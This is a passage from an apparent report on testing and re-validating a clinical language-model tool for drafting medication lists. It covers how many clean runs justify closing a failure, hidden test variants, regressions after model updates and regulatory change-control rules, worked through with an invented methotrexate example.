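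Wu and colleagues also compared the AI systems with an even lower standard, doing nothing. Inaction could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. Every system meets that standard, but few patients whose doctors are seeking specialist advice would otherwise get no care. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 US physicians, who did better with AI help than with conventional resources. Even with AI help, the physicians scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone, partly because they left out useful suggestions.

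Results like these have encouraged bolder claims. In a JAMA commentary, Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argued that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not those physicians use AI. Sumant Ranji, one of Wu's co-authors, urges caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which measures structures, processes and outcomes. His caution applies to the poisoning study, which graded documents and did not track patient outcomes.

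Even a fair comparison of averages may not show that clinicians' and models' errors spread differently. A clinician's mistake usually affects one patient, while a model can repeat a mistake at every practice that uses it. But a manufacturer can correct a model everywhere at once, which nobody can do with clinicians.

Without the tool, staff at the invented practices would copy the lists by hand, and the practices could measure how often those staff make the same error. The practices handle about 1,200 methotrexate letters a year, so a pharmacist could compare last year's letters with the lists that staff entered. If the pharmacist found ten weekly doses entered as daily, version 2.5, which produces about 15 wrong drafts a year, would be safer on this error as long as clinicians caught more than a third of those drafts. If the pharmacist found only one, clinicians would have to catch 14 of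 the 15 to match the staff's record.

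## How to show that a failure has been fixed

Every team needs a way to tell that a repair has worked. A team that blocks releases over open failures needs it to decide when to lift the block, and a team that judges versions by their error rates needs it to confirm that a rate has really fallen.

In ordinary software, it is usually simple to show that a failure has been fixed. A programmer changes the faulty line and runs the failed test again. The same input normally gives the same output, so one pass is good evidence. Language models are harder to check because the same letter can produce a correct draft on one run and a wrong one on the next, and because a repair may work only for the wording the testers used.

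Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of runs on a given case. A team that closes entries after one clean rerun would close 90% of entries for such errors without repairing anything.

### How much medical answers vary between runs

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, had GPT-5.2 sort 50 telephone triage cases into five levels of urgency, ten times each. The model was right every time on 28 cases, wrong every time on 12, and right on only some runs for the other 10. When an error occurs on every run, a single rerun shows whether the repair did anything. A case with mixed results can pass a rerun by chance, even if the repair did nothing.

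When a model repeats a task, its actions can vary as well as its answers. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models tasks in a simulated hospital record system and ran each task five times with identical inputs. At a fairly high randomness setting, the larger model placed orders in 43 tasks. In 26 of them it placed an order on some runs but not others, and in 28 a clinical detail of the order changed, such as a code, a recorded value or a dose. In 22 of the 43, all five runs failed the benchmark even though the orders differed. A repair may likewise replace one wrong order with another without changing the verdict, so a register should keep the output of every run. Both models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

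Older studies disagree widely on how consistently models answer a repeated question. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when researchers repeated the question. It also cites a study on head and neck cancer in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The newest models' results still vary between attempts, at least outside medicine. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 44% of tasks on all eight attempts, failed 13% on all eight and had mixed results on the remaining 43%.

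Consistency also does not predict accuracy. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, ran diagnostic cases 100 times each and found no correlation between the two. They scored consistency by comparing the responses' overall meaning. This suits a diagnostic discussion, but the score would barely change if "weekly" became "daily" in a long medication list.

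Many developers try to remove the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. This often fails on shared servers. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a model running at temperature zero searched clinical notes for identifying details, and its false alarms ranged from 310 to 329 across five identical trials. Another model in the study, Claude Opus 4.8, did not accept a temperature setting. Bellibatlu and colleagues got perfectly repeatable answers at temperature zero on their own machine, but only while it handled one request at a time.

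### How many clean runs are enough?

Let *p* be the share of runs in which the failure occurs and *n* the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, so a tester who has seen *n* clean runs can ask how high *p* could be before such a result would have become unlikely. Taking 5% as unlikely gives:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

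This is the upper 95% limit. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs would be below 5%. The limit is roughly 3/*n*, which is easy to work out by hand, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p* and ln(0.05) is close to −3.

| Clean runs | Upper 95% limit | Shortcut, 3/*n* | Chance that a failure in 2% of runs never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 90% |
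| 20 | 14% | 15% | 67% |
| 240 | 1.2% | 1.25% | 0.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, a test of twenty runs will miss it about two times in three. At the invented practices, which produce 1,200 methotrexate letters a year, that failure rate would mean 24 wrong drafts a year. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* recommends that future studies repeat high-risk prompts at least three to five times. That is enough to notice that a model's answers are unstable, but five clean runs are too few to justify closing an entry.

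The formula also casts doubt on how the team first closed F-014. Version 2.4 produced 240 drafts without the error, which puts its error rate below about 1.2%. Version 2.5 then made the error three times, in 1.25% of its drafts. Version 2.4 may have been almost as prone to the error. If the two versions were equally prone to it, all three errors would fall in version 2.5's batch about one time in eight.

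Teams must also count every run since the last change, because a team that repeats a failed test until it passes can close failures it hasn't fixed. For example, if a failure occurs in 2% of runs and a team tests in batches of 20, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of five batches will show no failures.

Running every case thousands of times would be wasteful. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem in "flaky" tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) suggests a few reruns for routine changes, more for nightly testing, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness. A clinical team could likewise reserve its largest batches of runs for high-severity entries.

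### When clean runs mislead

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that they are done under the conditions of real use. Testers can break the first assumption without noticing if they fix the random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices) to make a test repeatable. The runs are then what Bellibatlu and colleagues call "one draw repeated", and three hundred of them may give no more evidence than one.

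The 240 clean drafts came from only 12 letters, run repeatedly. If the error depends mainly on how a letter is laid out, the relevant sample size is 12, and by the same formula up to 22% of methotrexate letters could still trigger the error. The team would have learned more from 240 different letters run once each.

The second assumption fails if the tested system differs from the one that clinicians use. Pu, Chang and colleagues (*Challenges of Auditing*, 2026) sent 50 patients' questions to the same OpenAI models through ChatGPT and through the programming interface that most researchers use. They sent each question three times by each route. For GPT-5.3, about 65% of the clinical concepts that either of two answers added to the question appeared in both when the answers came by the same route, and about 62% when they came by different routes. The route therefore affected clinical content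 less than ordinary variation between runs did, although it had larger effects on length, formatting and how often the model asked for more information. The tests used no chat history or connected medical records, which could widen the gap.

The manufacturer of the medication tool controls its own prompt and settings, so it can test exactly what the practices will use. Its use of synthetic letters is a bigger concern, because real letters contain scanning errors, crossed-out doses and abbreviations that nobody thought to include in the synthetic ones. However many tests the tool passes on tidy letters, they cannot rule out errors that occur only when a letter has these features.

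### A closure protocol for the methotrexate entry

A stricter test for F-014 would combine five sets of cases. The team would finalize the sets and the pass rule before seeing any results.

| Cases | Runs | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Letter 117, unchanged | 300 | Whether the original failure still occurs |
| Reworded versions of letter 117 | 300 versions, once each | Whether the repair depends on the wording: "every Monday", "10 mg/wk", "four 2.5 mg tablets weekly", the drugs in another order |
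| Letters about other drugs that patients don't take daily | 300 letters, once each | Whether the repair covers the kind of error: weekly alendronic acid, weekly semaglutide injections, fentanyl patches changed every three days |
| Held-out methotrexate letters | 300 letters, once each | Whether the repair works on letters the developers have never seen |
| The other 388 letters in the test set | 3 each | Whether the repair has damaged anything else |

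To pass, the new version must make no frequency errors in the first four sets and no new high-severity errors in the fifth. Clinicians grade any other new failure, and it gets its own entry in the register. The protocol requires about 2,400 drafts, but a short program can compare most of them with the expected list, so clinicians need to read only the mismatches.

Rewordings are worth including because models can change their answers when only the wording changes. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and rephrased each question without changing its clinical meaning. GPT-5-mini changed its answer for 19.3% of the rephrasings and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 22.8%. Those rates come from the 500 questions on which models changed their answers most often, so typical rates would be lower. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even strong models changed their triage recommendations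 because of clinically irrelevant differences in patients' messages.

The testers should also run the old version on the new letters. If version 2.3, which had the original fault, never makes the error on these letters, a clean result from the repaired version is not evidence that the repair worked.

A model can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. If the new prompt led it to write "weekly" beside every mention of methotrexate, it would pass on every letter that gives a weekly dose but fail on letters with no clear frequency, for which the tool should ask the clinician to confirm the dose. The held-out set therefore needs some letters with no clear frequency. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem in 16 AI systems that audited patient records. The systems reached the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases, but accuracy fell by 4.8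 to 14.8 percentage points when the researchers counted only verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut.

Total scores are a poor way to check whether a fix has caused damage elsewhere. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations, one model scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 in three rounds with the same configuration. A team that made a change that had no effect between the first two rounds would have credited it with a gain of 8.5 points. Stable totals can also hide changes in individual results. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* found similar overall performance in three runs, but any two runs agreed on only 95.1% to 96.6% of the labels. The team should therefore run the old and new versions several times each and compare them letter by letter.

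If all 300 held-out drafts are clean, the error rate on letters like those is probably below 1%, which would still allow up to 12 wrong drafts a year. The team can't pool the first four sets to claim an error rate below 0.25%, because 300 rewordings of one letter do not represent the letters that hospitals send. The protocol will also reject some good repairs. A repair that cut the error to 0.1% of drafts in all four sets would show at least one error in 1,200 runs about 70% of the time. If an error appears, the team should leave the entry open or defer it with a control in place.

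### Clearing the register without making the tool safer

Developers have to read the register to fix the failures in it, so they know which cases the testers will run again. They might paste the 12 letters into the prompt as examples, train the model on them, or keep adjusting the prompt until all 12 come out right. Even when done in good faith, such repairs can fix little beyond the recorded letters, so every entry in the register can be closed while the error rate in practice hardly changes.

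Testing on hidden variants makes it harder for developers to pass by tuning a new version to the known letters. Somebody outside the development team writes the variants, stores them where developers have no access and reports only how many the new version got right. A much lower score on the hidden letters than on the known ones is a warning sign. If a version gets all 300 known letters right but only 288 of 300 hidden ones, the developers have probably tuned it to the known letters.

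Hidden cases become less reliable as a test with repeated use, even if nobody leaks them. If developers submit 20 prompts and keep the one with the best hidden score, they have in effect tuned the tool to the hidden letters. The testers should therefore release used cases to the developers and write new ones for the next decision. A new batch may be easier than the last, which is another reason to run the old version on it too. A fixed set such as AEGIS's "golden" set is still useful for comparing versions over several years, but a team that uses the same letters for every closure decision will gradually select versions that do well on those particular letters.

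### EvalRx and repairs that break other cases

*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that enforces some of these rules. AI agents look for patterns in a model's failures, propose a cause and test it, then try repairs that range from a new prompt to retraining. The system sets some cases aside before the agents begin. The agents search for a repair on the remaining cases and commit to one, along with a rule for judging its success, before they compare the repaired model with the unchanged one on the cases they have not seen.

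Under the published rules, the system accepts a repair only if:

- the evidence supports the proposed cause
- the targeted behaviour improves by more than a set minimum
- any damage to other behaviour stays within a set limit, compared with both the previous version and the original one
- the repair is of a type that people have approved in advance.

After accepting a repair, the system is meant to audit the new version with fresh cases. Liu and colleagues tried the method on general, non-clinical benchmarks for text, images and audio. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points across all 12 combinations of model family and input type. For three repairs, they also counted the individual cases that changed. The last column here is calculated from the published percentages.

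| Task | Accuracy before and after | Cases fixed | Cases broken | Share of previously correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 49.2% to 79.7% | 45 | 6 | 6 of 63 (10%) |
| Sorting words | 12.0% to 25.6% | 22 | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Questions about audio | 43.0% to 60.2% | 30 | 8 | 8 of 55 (15%) |

After the repair, accuracy at sorting words more than doubled, but a third of the previously correct answers became wrong. Some of the changes in both directions may reflect ordinary variation between runs. In a clinical tool, each newly wrong answer would be a new failure, and a single lethal one could outweigh all 22 failures that the repair had fixed. A clinical team using this method would have to grade the new failures for severity before accepting a repair.

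The audio repair also did not follow the first rule, because the tests did not support any of the proposed causes. Liu and colleagues report it separately as a measured improvement with no confirmed explanation. This distinction is useful for a register, which can continue to list a cause as "suspected" after the failure has gone.

Two parts of the method remain untested. The experiments accepted at most one repair for each model and task, so they do not show whether a second repair would undo the first. The researchers also had few examples of each failure, so the agents chose repairs using the same cases they had used for diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that this may favour repairs tailored to those cases, although the final comparison on unseen cases gives some protection.

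### VERA-MH and failures hidden behind other failures

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how safely chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. A language model plays 100 simulated patients, whose details clinicians checked, and has two conversations of up to 30 turns as each patient. A second model rates every conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the person to human help. Clinicians who rated the same conversations agreed well with one another (chance-corrected agreement of 0.77), and the second model agreed with them about as well.

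Two conversations per patient are reasonable for estimating an overall failure rate. If a chatbot failed in 1% of all conversations, 200 conversations across 100 patients would reveal at least one failure about 87% of the time. But two conversations are far too few to close a register entry about one patient, because a failure that occurs in 10% of conversations with that patient would appear in neither about 81% of the time.

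The judge works through a series of mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with the most serious, and moves on to the next dimension once it finds a failure. This is efficient for rating a chatbot, and the failure it reports should be the worst in that dimension, but a register built from these results can miss other failures. Suppose a chatbot encourages a harmful plan and also never mentions human help, and both problems fall under the same dimension. The judge reports only the first. When developers fix it, the second appears in the results and looks as if the fix caused it. Belli and colleagues note that the judge could go through every question instead, and a team that uses such a test for its register should set it up that way.

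They also warn that developers could tune a chatbot to the 100 patients. The conversations are new each time, which makes answers harder to memorise, but the patients' characteristics are public and do not change. A team could reduce this risk by writing some of its own patients and keeping them private.

### When a fixed check is cheaper to verify

Proving that a model almost never makes an error can take more cases than a team has. The manufacturer of the medication tool allows 0.5 wrong methotrexate lists a year in patients' records, or about one in 2,400 methotrexate letters. If clean drafts were the only evidence, the team would need about 7,200 of them, each from a different letter, to show that the model meets that limit without help from clinicians. The practices take six years to receive that many methotrexate letters.

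The dose-frequency check needed only 300 test lists. It requires less evidence than the model because it only has to catch about 15 wrong drafts a year. Testers can also use a different wording in every test, because ordinary code does not need a repeat run on the same line.

Using deterministic code for part of a system does not make the rest predictable. In Janiszewski and colleagues' triage system, a language model answers yes-or-no questions from a nurses' guideline, and ordinary code picks the level of care from the most urgent "yes". The system was right in all ten runs on 47 of 50 cases, compared with 28 for the model alone. Much of that gain came from the guideline, since the model was right every time on 43 cases when it read the guideline and chose the level of care itself. Even correct code can pick the wrong level of care if the model wrongly answers "yes". The system also did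 much worse on two outside sets of cases, with accuracy of 41% and 58%, partly because those cases left out details that the guideline needs. Testers could check the code once for each pattern of answers, but they would still have to run the model's part many times.

A fixed check therefore takes less work when code can recognise the failure from the text. Code can easily spot a methotrexate line without a weekly dose, but it has nothing to search for when the model never considered a diagnosis. Detecting a drug missing from the list is of intermediate difficulty. Code can compare the drug names in the letter with those in the draft, but it has to handle misspellings and drugs that the letter mentions only because the patient has stopped taking them. The team would have to test those cases too.

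The check also has to be switched on at each practice. The configuration recorded for F-014 includes "dose checks off", and 300 successful tests at the manufacturer would not protect a practice whose copy had the same setting. Before go-live, somebody at each practice should put one wrong methotrexate list through the installed system and confirm that the check stops it.

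## What happens to the register when the system changes

When a practice confirms that the dose-frequency check works, the result applies to the system as it was tested. Within days, the manufacturer may edit the prompt, the model's supplier may replace the model, or a colleague may switch the check off. Each entry in the register records the version and configuration in which testers saw the failure, so after a change somebody has to decide how far the entry still applies.

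### What counts as a change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to released AI systems into three layers. The model layer covers retraining and compression. The system layer covers everything around the model, such as prompts, safety filters, retrieved documents and the rules that route each request to a model. The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the programming interface to the same model.

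Clinical tools also change when people put them to new uses or when their surroundings change. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, separates suppliers' updates from local changes such as new analysers or report formats, because the two may need different kinds of revalidation. For the invented medication tool, the full range might look like this:

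| What changes | Example | Who might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer model, or a compressed copy that is cheaper to run | The model's supplier or the manufacturer |
| Prompt | New wording for the instruction to copy each drug's frequency | The manufacturer |
| Retrieved sources | A new edition of the drug dictionary that the tool consults | The dictionary's publisher |
| Guardrails | The dose-frequency check goes off, or gets a new word list | The manufacturer or the practice |
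| Settings | A different temperature, or a rule that sends requests to a smaller model at busy times | The supplier or the manufacturer |
| Intended use | Practices start to issue repeat prescriptions from the drafts | The practice |
| Surroundings | A hospital redesigns its letters | The hospital |

The tool's own version number could stay at 2.5 through most of these changes.

### Updates that nobody announces

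Many manufacturers send each request to a supplier over the internet and ask for a model by name, instead of running one themselves. That name may be an alias, which the supplier can point to a newer model at any time. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of "deepseek-chat", which has referred to several different models since it became available in May 2024. A dated name, or snapshot, is meant to refer to one fixed model.

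Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model suppliers on what they disclose about changes after release. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only five documented a name that customers can use to stay on a fixed version, and only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one tested in the safety evaluation. One person did the scoring from public documents, and a co-author checked the evidence. Suppliers may disclose more to a manufacturer under a private contract.

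A snapshot doesn't rule out every change either, because a supplier can change a filter or a routing rule while keeping the same name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one service. Changes limited to one interface can be just as hard to detect. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* describes how OpenAI's 4o model became excessively agreeable in the chat interface but not in the programming interface, so tests through the programming interface would have missed the problem.

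The manufacturer can watch for silent updates by running a small fixed set of cases every night. With 240 methotrexate drafts a night, it would have about a 95% chance of catching the error on the first night if it returned at version 2.5's rate of 1.25%, provided the runs were independent. The manufacturer should read its contract first, because six of the nine suppliers had terms that restrict benchmarking or might discourage it by forbidding some competitive uses.

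*Test Before You Deploy* also proposes "compatibility gates", automatic checks that block an update until it meets the deployer's standards and somebody has reviewed it. These gates work well when the deployer can postpone the update, but if the supplier has already switched the model, they can only alert the deployer.

### What an old entry proves about a new version

Suppose a team tests two versions of a tool on the same 1,000 cases. Version A fails 40 and version B fails 30.

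| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 942 | 18 | 960 |
| **A wrong** | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| **Total** | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

If the team retests only the 40 entries on its register, it finds that 28 no longer fail and 12 still do. Failures seem to have fallen by 70%, but they have fallen by only 25%, because the retest misses 18 new failures. Those make up 60% of version B's 30 failures.

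If the team sampled 150 of the other 960 cases, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 18 new failures. But if only one of the 18 could kill a patient, the sample would miss that one 84% of the time.

An old entry has three possible uses when testing a new version, and it works best as a test to repeat. Letter 117 can go through any later version of the medication tool, and the expected output will still be "once weekly" unless the letter's meaning or the tool's purpose has changed.

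Old entries on the register may also show where the tool is weak. In the example, version B fails 30% of the cases on the register but only 1.9% of the rest, so a case on the register is about 16 times as likely to fail as any other. That is a good reason to write more test cases similar to old entries, but testing should also cover other cases because most of B's failures are outside the register.

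An old entry is very weak evidence for a release decision until somebody reruns it on the new version. F-014 was closed on version 2.4, but version 2.5 made the same error. An entry that was open on the old version doesn't prove that the new one is unsafe either. The history of repairs is still useful after the system changes. If the same failure has come back twice after a change of prompt, the team has good grounds to insist on a control outside the model.

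All of these comparisons are less certain when each version is run only once. If 60 cases each fail half the time, running an unchanged version twice would make about 15 look repaired and another 15 look newly broken. In the 1,000-case example, even the overall improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the 46 cases that changed would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 18 about 18% of the time. Running each version several times reduces this uncertainty, as it does when testing a repair.

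### Research on negative flips

Machine learning researchers call a new failure a "negative flip". Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, trace the idea to work on image recognition by Yan and colleagues in 2021, which Xie and colleagues extended to language models the same year. The negative flip rate is the share of previously correct cases that the new version gets wrong:

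*Negative flip rate = new failures ÷ cases the old version got right*

For versions A and B this is 18 ÷ 960, or 1.9%. Yan and colleagues tried to train models directly for backward compatibility, meaning that the new model still gets right whatever the old one got right. In 2024 Echterhoff and colleagues built an adapter, a small trained addition to a model, that cut negative flips by up to 40%. Neither method is much use to a manufacturer that rents its model over the internet and cannot retrain it.

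A team can use the old model's confidence to help predict which cases an update will break, but how well this works seems to depend on the task. Sheng and Lu tested it on five updates to small open models by pairing questions that broke with questions that survived. On a large multiple-choice test, the old model had been less confident about the question that broke in 74% to 84% of pairs. On a set of programming problems the figure was 44% to 64%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Clinical drafting is more like programming in this respect, because the model writes a long output and any line of it may be wrong.

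Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old version. This gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old version got some of those requests wrong too.

### How often updates break things

Medical studies of version changes tend to count changed answers or compare totals, so they give only a rough idea of how common new failures are. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on 12 scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to the guidelines and some were further away. Twelve scenarios are too few to estimate a rate, and ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the change.

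*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* used much more data. GPT-4 read interviews from a clinical trial and judged what had happened to each patient. Its agreement, sensitivity and specificity all differed significantly between September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. But even small differences can be significant in a large sample, and a significance test does not show which patients GPT-4 newly misjudged.

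Medical research has a related problem when it pools results from several versions of a model. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) criticizes a review of mental health studies for treating "GPT-4" as one model, although the name covered a series of snapshots that behaved differently. GPT-4's accuracy on one test of prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that the most recent group of models had the highest average score, but results within each group varied so much that the researchers warn against using a model's release date as a guide to its clinical performance. They advise hospitals to freeze the version in use and evaluate again before any upgrade.

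The clearest counts of what changes between model versions come from outside medicine. Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested old and new versions of two small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall and was reliably better on 306 questions, but it was reliably worse on 254. Accuracy on half of these 560 questions changed by 90 percentage points or more, far too much to be luck in ten runs.

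Cacioli's other pair, Llama 3 and 3.1, is harder to use because the published counts of changed questions differ (426 in one place, 591 in another). It does show the risk of running each question only once. A single run missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. The newer Llama got worse at physics and the newer Qwen at law, so a team can't use another manufacturer's list of new failures.

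What the prompt states affects which behaviours get worse when the model is updated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how well versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met particular requirements, and found that 22.9% of cases got worse after an update. Large losses were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. For example, one small GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim, which the prompt had not explicitly requested. For the medication tool, this suggests that the prompt should state every behaviour that matters to safety, including what to do when a letter gives no frequency, even if the current model already does it without being told.

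Going back to an older version also introduces errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had language models judge whether search results were relevant. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. A different prompt produced much higher losses for nearly all model families.

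All these rates come from small open models or from models that suppliers have since replaced. Each update to today's strongest models may cause fewer new errors, but no published count for a clinical tool shows this.

### Evaluations that ran several rounds

The best public record of a clinical tool changing from round to round is a study by Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for Tortus AI at the time. They ran 18 experiments on notes of medical consultations, with 25 consultations in each. Two doctors checked each note for hallucinations (statements that the consultation did not support) and omissions, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Later researchers borrowed the study's major and minor grades for errors.

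Across all 18 experiments, 191 of 12,999 note sentences contained a hallucination (1.47%), and the reviewers graded 84 of these (44%) as major. The notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences spoken in the consultations (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. These averages do not describe any one version of the tool, because experiment 5 alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations and clinicians wrote the notes themselves in experiment 17.

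The individual rounds are more informative:

| Experiment | What changed | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A prompt in three parts: goal, template and style | 4 major, 5 minor | 24 | 114 |
| 5 | The model first listed the facts, then wrote the note from the list | 25 major, 29 minor | 47 | 188 |
| 8 | A revised template and style rules | 1 major | 10 | 74 |
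| 6 | Output in a fixed structure for record systems | 4 in all | 61 | 130 |
| 11 | The same, after three rounds of prompt edits | 3 in all, 2 of them major | 0 | 54 |

The tool used the same GPT-4 snapshot throughout, at temperature zero, so the changes in this table came from prompts and workflow alone. Listing the facts first made every kind of error more common, even though it sounds like a safety measure. Asgari and colleagues dropped that approach without a clinical safety assessment. Experiment 16, which introduced a new template method, also produced more major hallucinations and minor omissions than experiment 8. A team that considered prompt edits too small to retest would have missed both increases in errors.

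Some improvements, such as the fall from 61 major omissions to none, are too large to be luck, but the fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be chance. Almost every round used the same practice consultations, so the final prompts may suit those conversations better than new ones. The totals also do not show whether the 10 major omissions in experiment 8 were among the 24 in experiment 3, or whether all 24 disappeared and 10 new ones appeared. A register with an entry for each omission would show which happened.

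A much larger testing programme has produced less usable evidence. It is run by Hippocratic AI, whose agents talk to patients by telephone. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a preprint by the company's chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), describes a method that concentrates on testing outputs, whereas conventional benchmarks depend on the quality of the input data. Hippocratic AI said that 6,234 licensed US clinicians had made more than 307,000 test calls by the launch of its third version, Polaris 3.0, and that it had also learned from 1.85 million patient calls with the first two versions.

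The vendor reported these figures about its own product. The only one that compares versions is patient satisfaction, which rose from 8.72 to 8.95 out of 10, but a patient can be satisfied with a call that gave the wrong dose. The total also covers the product's whole history, so it doesn't show how many calls tested Polaris 3.0 or how many answers that were right in version 2.0 became wrong in 3.0.

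### How rules deal with change

At UMass Chan Medical School in Massachusetts, the AI Assurance Lab's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* takes a strict position on old results. The lab assesses clinical AI tools for learners, using 25 scenarios, and its findings apply only to the version and configuration it tested. Changes that may trigger a reassessment include:

- a new model or system version
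- material changes to instructions, prompts or the logic that produces responses
- changes to retrieved sources, citations or the way the tool updates its evidence
- changes to guardrails, escalation rules or safety controls
- a new purpose, group of learners, clinical field or workflow
- changes that may affect commercial influence, privacy, logging or oversight.

The lab then decides whether the tool needs a limited or a full reassessment. Keeping this decision from the applicant is sensible, because a limited reassessment is cheaper and less likely to find new failures. But the list doesn't specify which triggers require which kind of reassessment, and it only works if the applicant knows that something has changed.

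Regulators cannot review every update to every product, so FDA uses predetermined change control plans, for which it reissued guidance in August 2025. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the protocol it will use to develop and test them, and their likely effect on benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

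Such a plan suits a change the manufacturer can specify, like retraining the same model on more letters. A plan is harder to write for whatever model the supplier releases next, because nobody can describe its behaviour in advance. The failure register can make the protocol stricter. For example, a manufacturer could promise to release an update only if every high-severity entry passes its retest and a full round finds no new high-severity failure.

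Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The Act leaves the provider to judge whether a new prompt affects compliance, and Abraham and Bucknall complain that rules of this kind rarely make clear when a change calls for re-evaluation. A new high-severity failure would be strong evidence that the change calls for it.

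These duties are not yet in force. Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

England's two standards are further behind. NHS England held 11 focus groups on them between January and July 2025, and all of them named AI governance and modern development practices among the critical gaps. The two gaps are connected. Many software teams now build, test and change small parts of a product in short cycles, but a safety case written once before launch suits a product that seldom changes.

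In its 2026 consultation, NHS England asked whether the standards themselves should accommodate modern development practices and whether they cover every phase of a product's life. It asked about AI only in a later, optional part on implementation guidance, and said that changes to the requirements would probably come from the earlier part on the standards. Respondents could still propose new requirements on AI in response to an open question.

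The distinction matters because the law has become stricter. Before July 2025, organisations only had to "have regard to" information standards. Since then, the law has allowed standards to carry a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. The current versions of the two standards keep the weaker duty, but NHS England expects future revisions to use the stronger one. It has promised to respond to the consultation with a proposed approach, but has not given a date.

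### A rule for carrying entries over

None of these rules covers the entries a team already has. A workable rule starts by giving each entry a separate status for each version. F-014 is closed on version 2.4 and deferred on version 2.5 with the dose-frequency check. If the practices go back to 2.4, they can see which entries apply, including those for errors that 2.5 had fixed.

Before a changed version goes live, the team should retest every open, deferred or closed entry that the change could affect. If the model or its prompt changes, the team should retest all of these entries. Each entry should get as many runs as its closure test requires.

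An entry should reopen automatically when a system change removes the reason for closing or deferring it, even if no one has seen a new failure. For example, if a prompt edit repaired a failure and the team then replaces the prompt, the old test record is no longer evidence that the failure is fixed. The entry can close again as soon as the system passes a retest, so reopening it adds little work if the repair still holds.

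| Change | Retest | Reopen automatically | Full new round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, retrained or compressed model | All entries | All closed high-severity entries, and any others that relied on the old model's behaviour | Yes |
| Prompt, template or model settings | All entries | Entries that the old prompt or settings had repaired | Yes |
| Retrieved source | Entries that involve the source | Entries that the old source had repaired | Yes, if the model reads the source |
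| Guardrail in ordinary code | Entries that rely on it, plus ordinary cases that it might wrongly stop | Entries deferred because of it | No, if the model's input and output stay the same |
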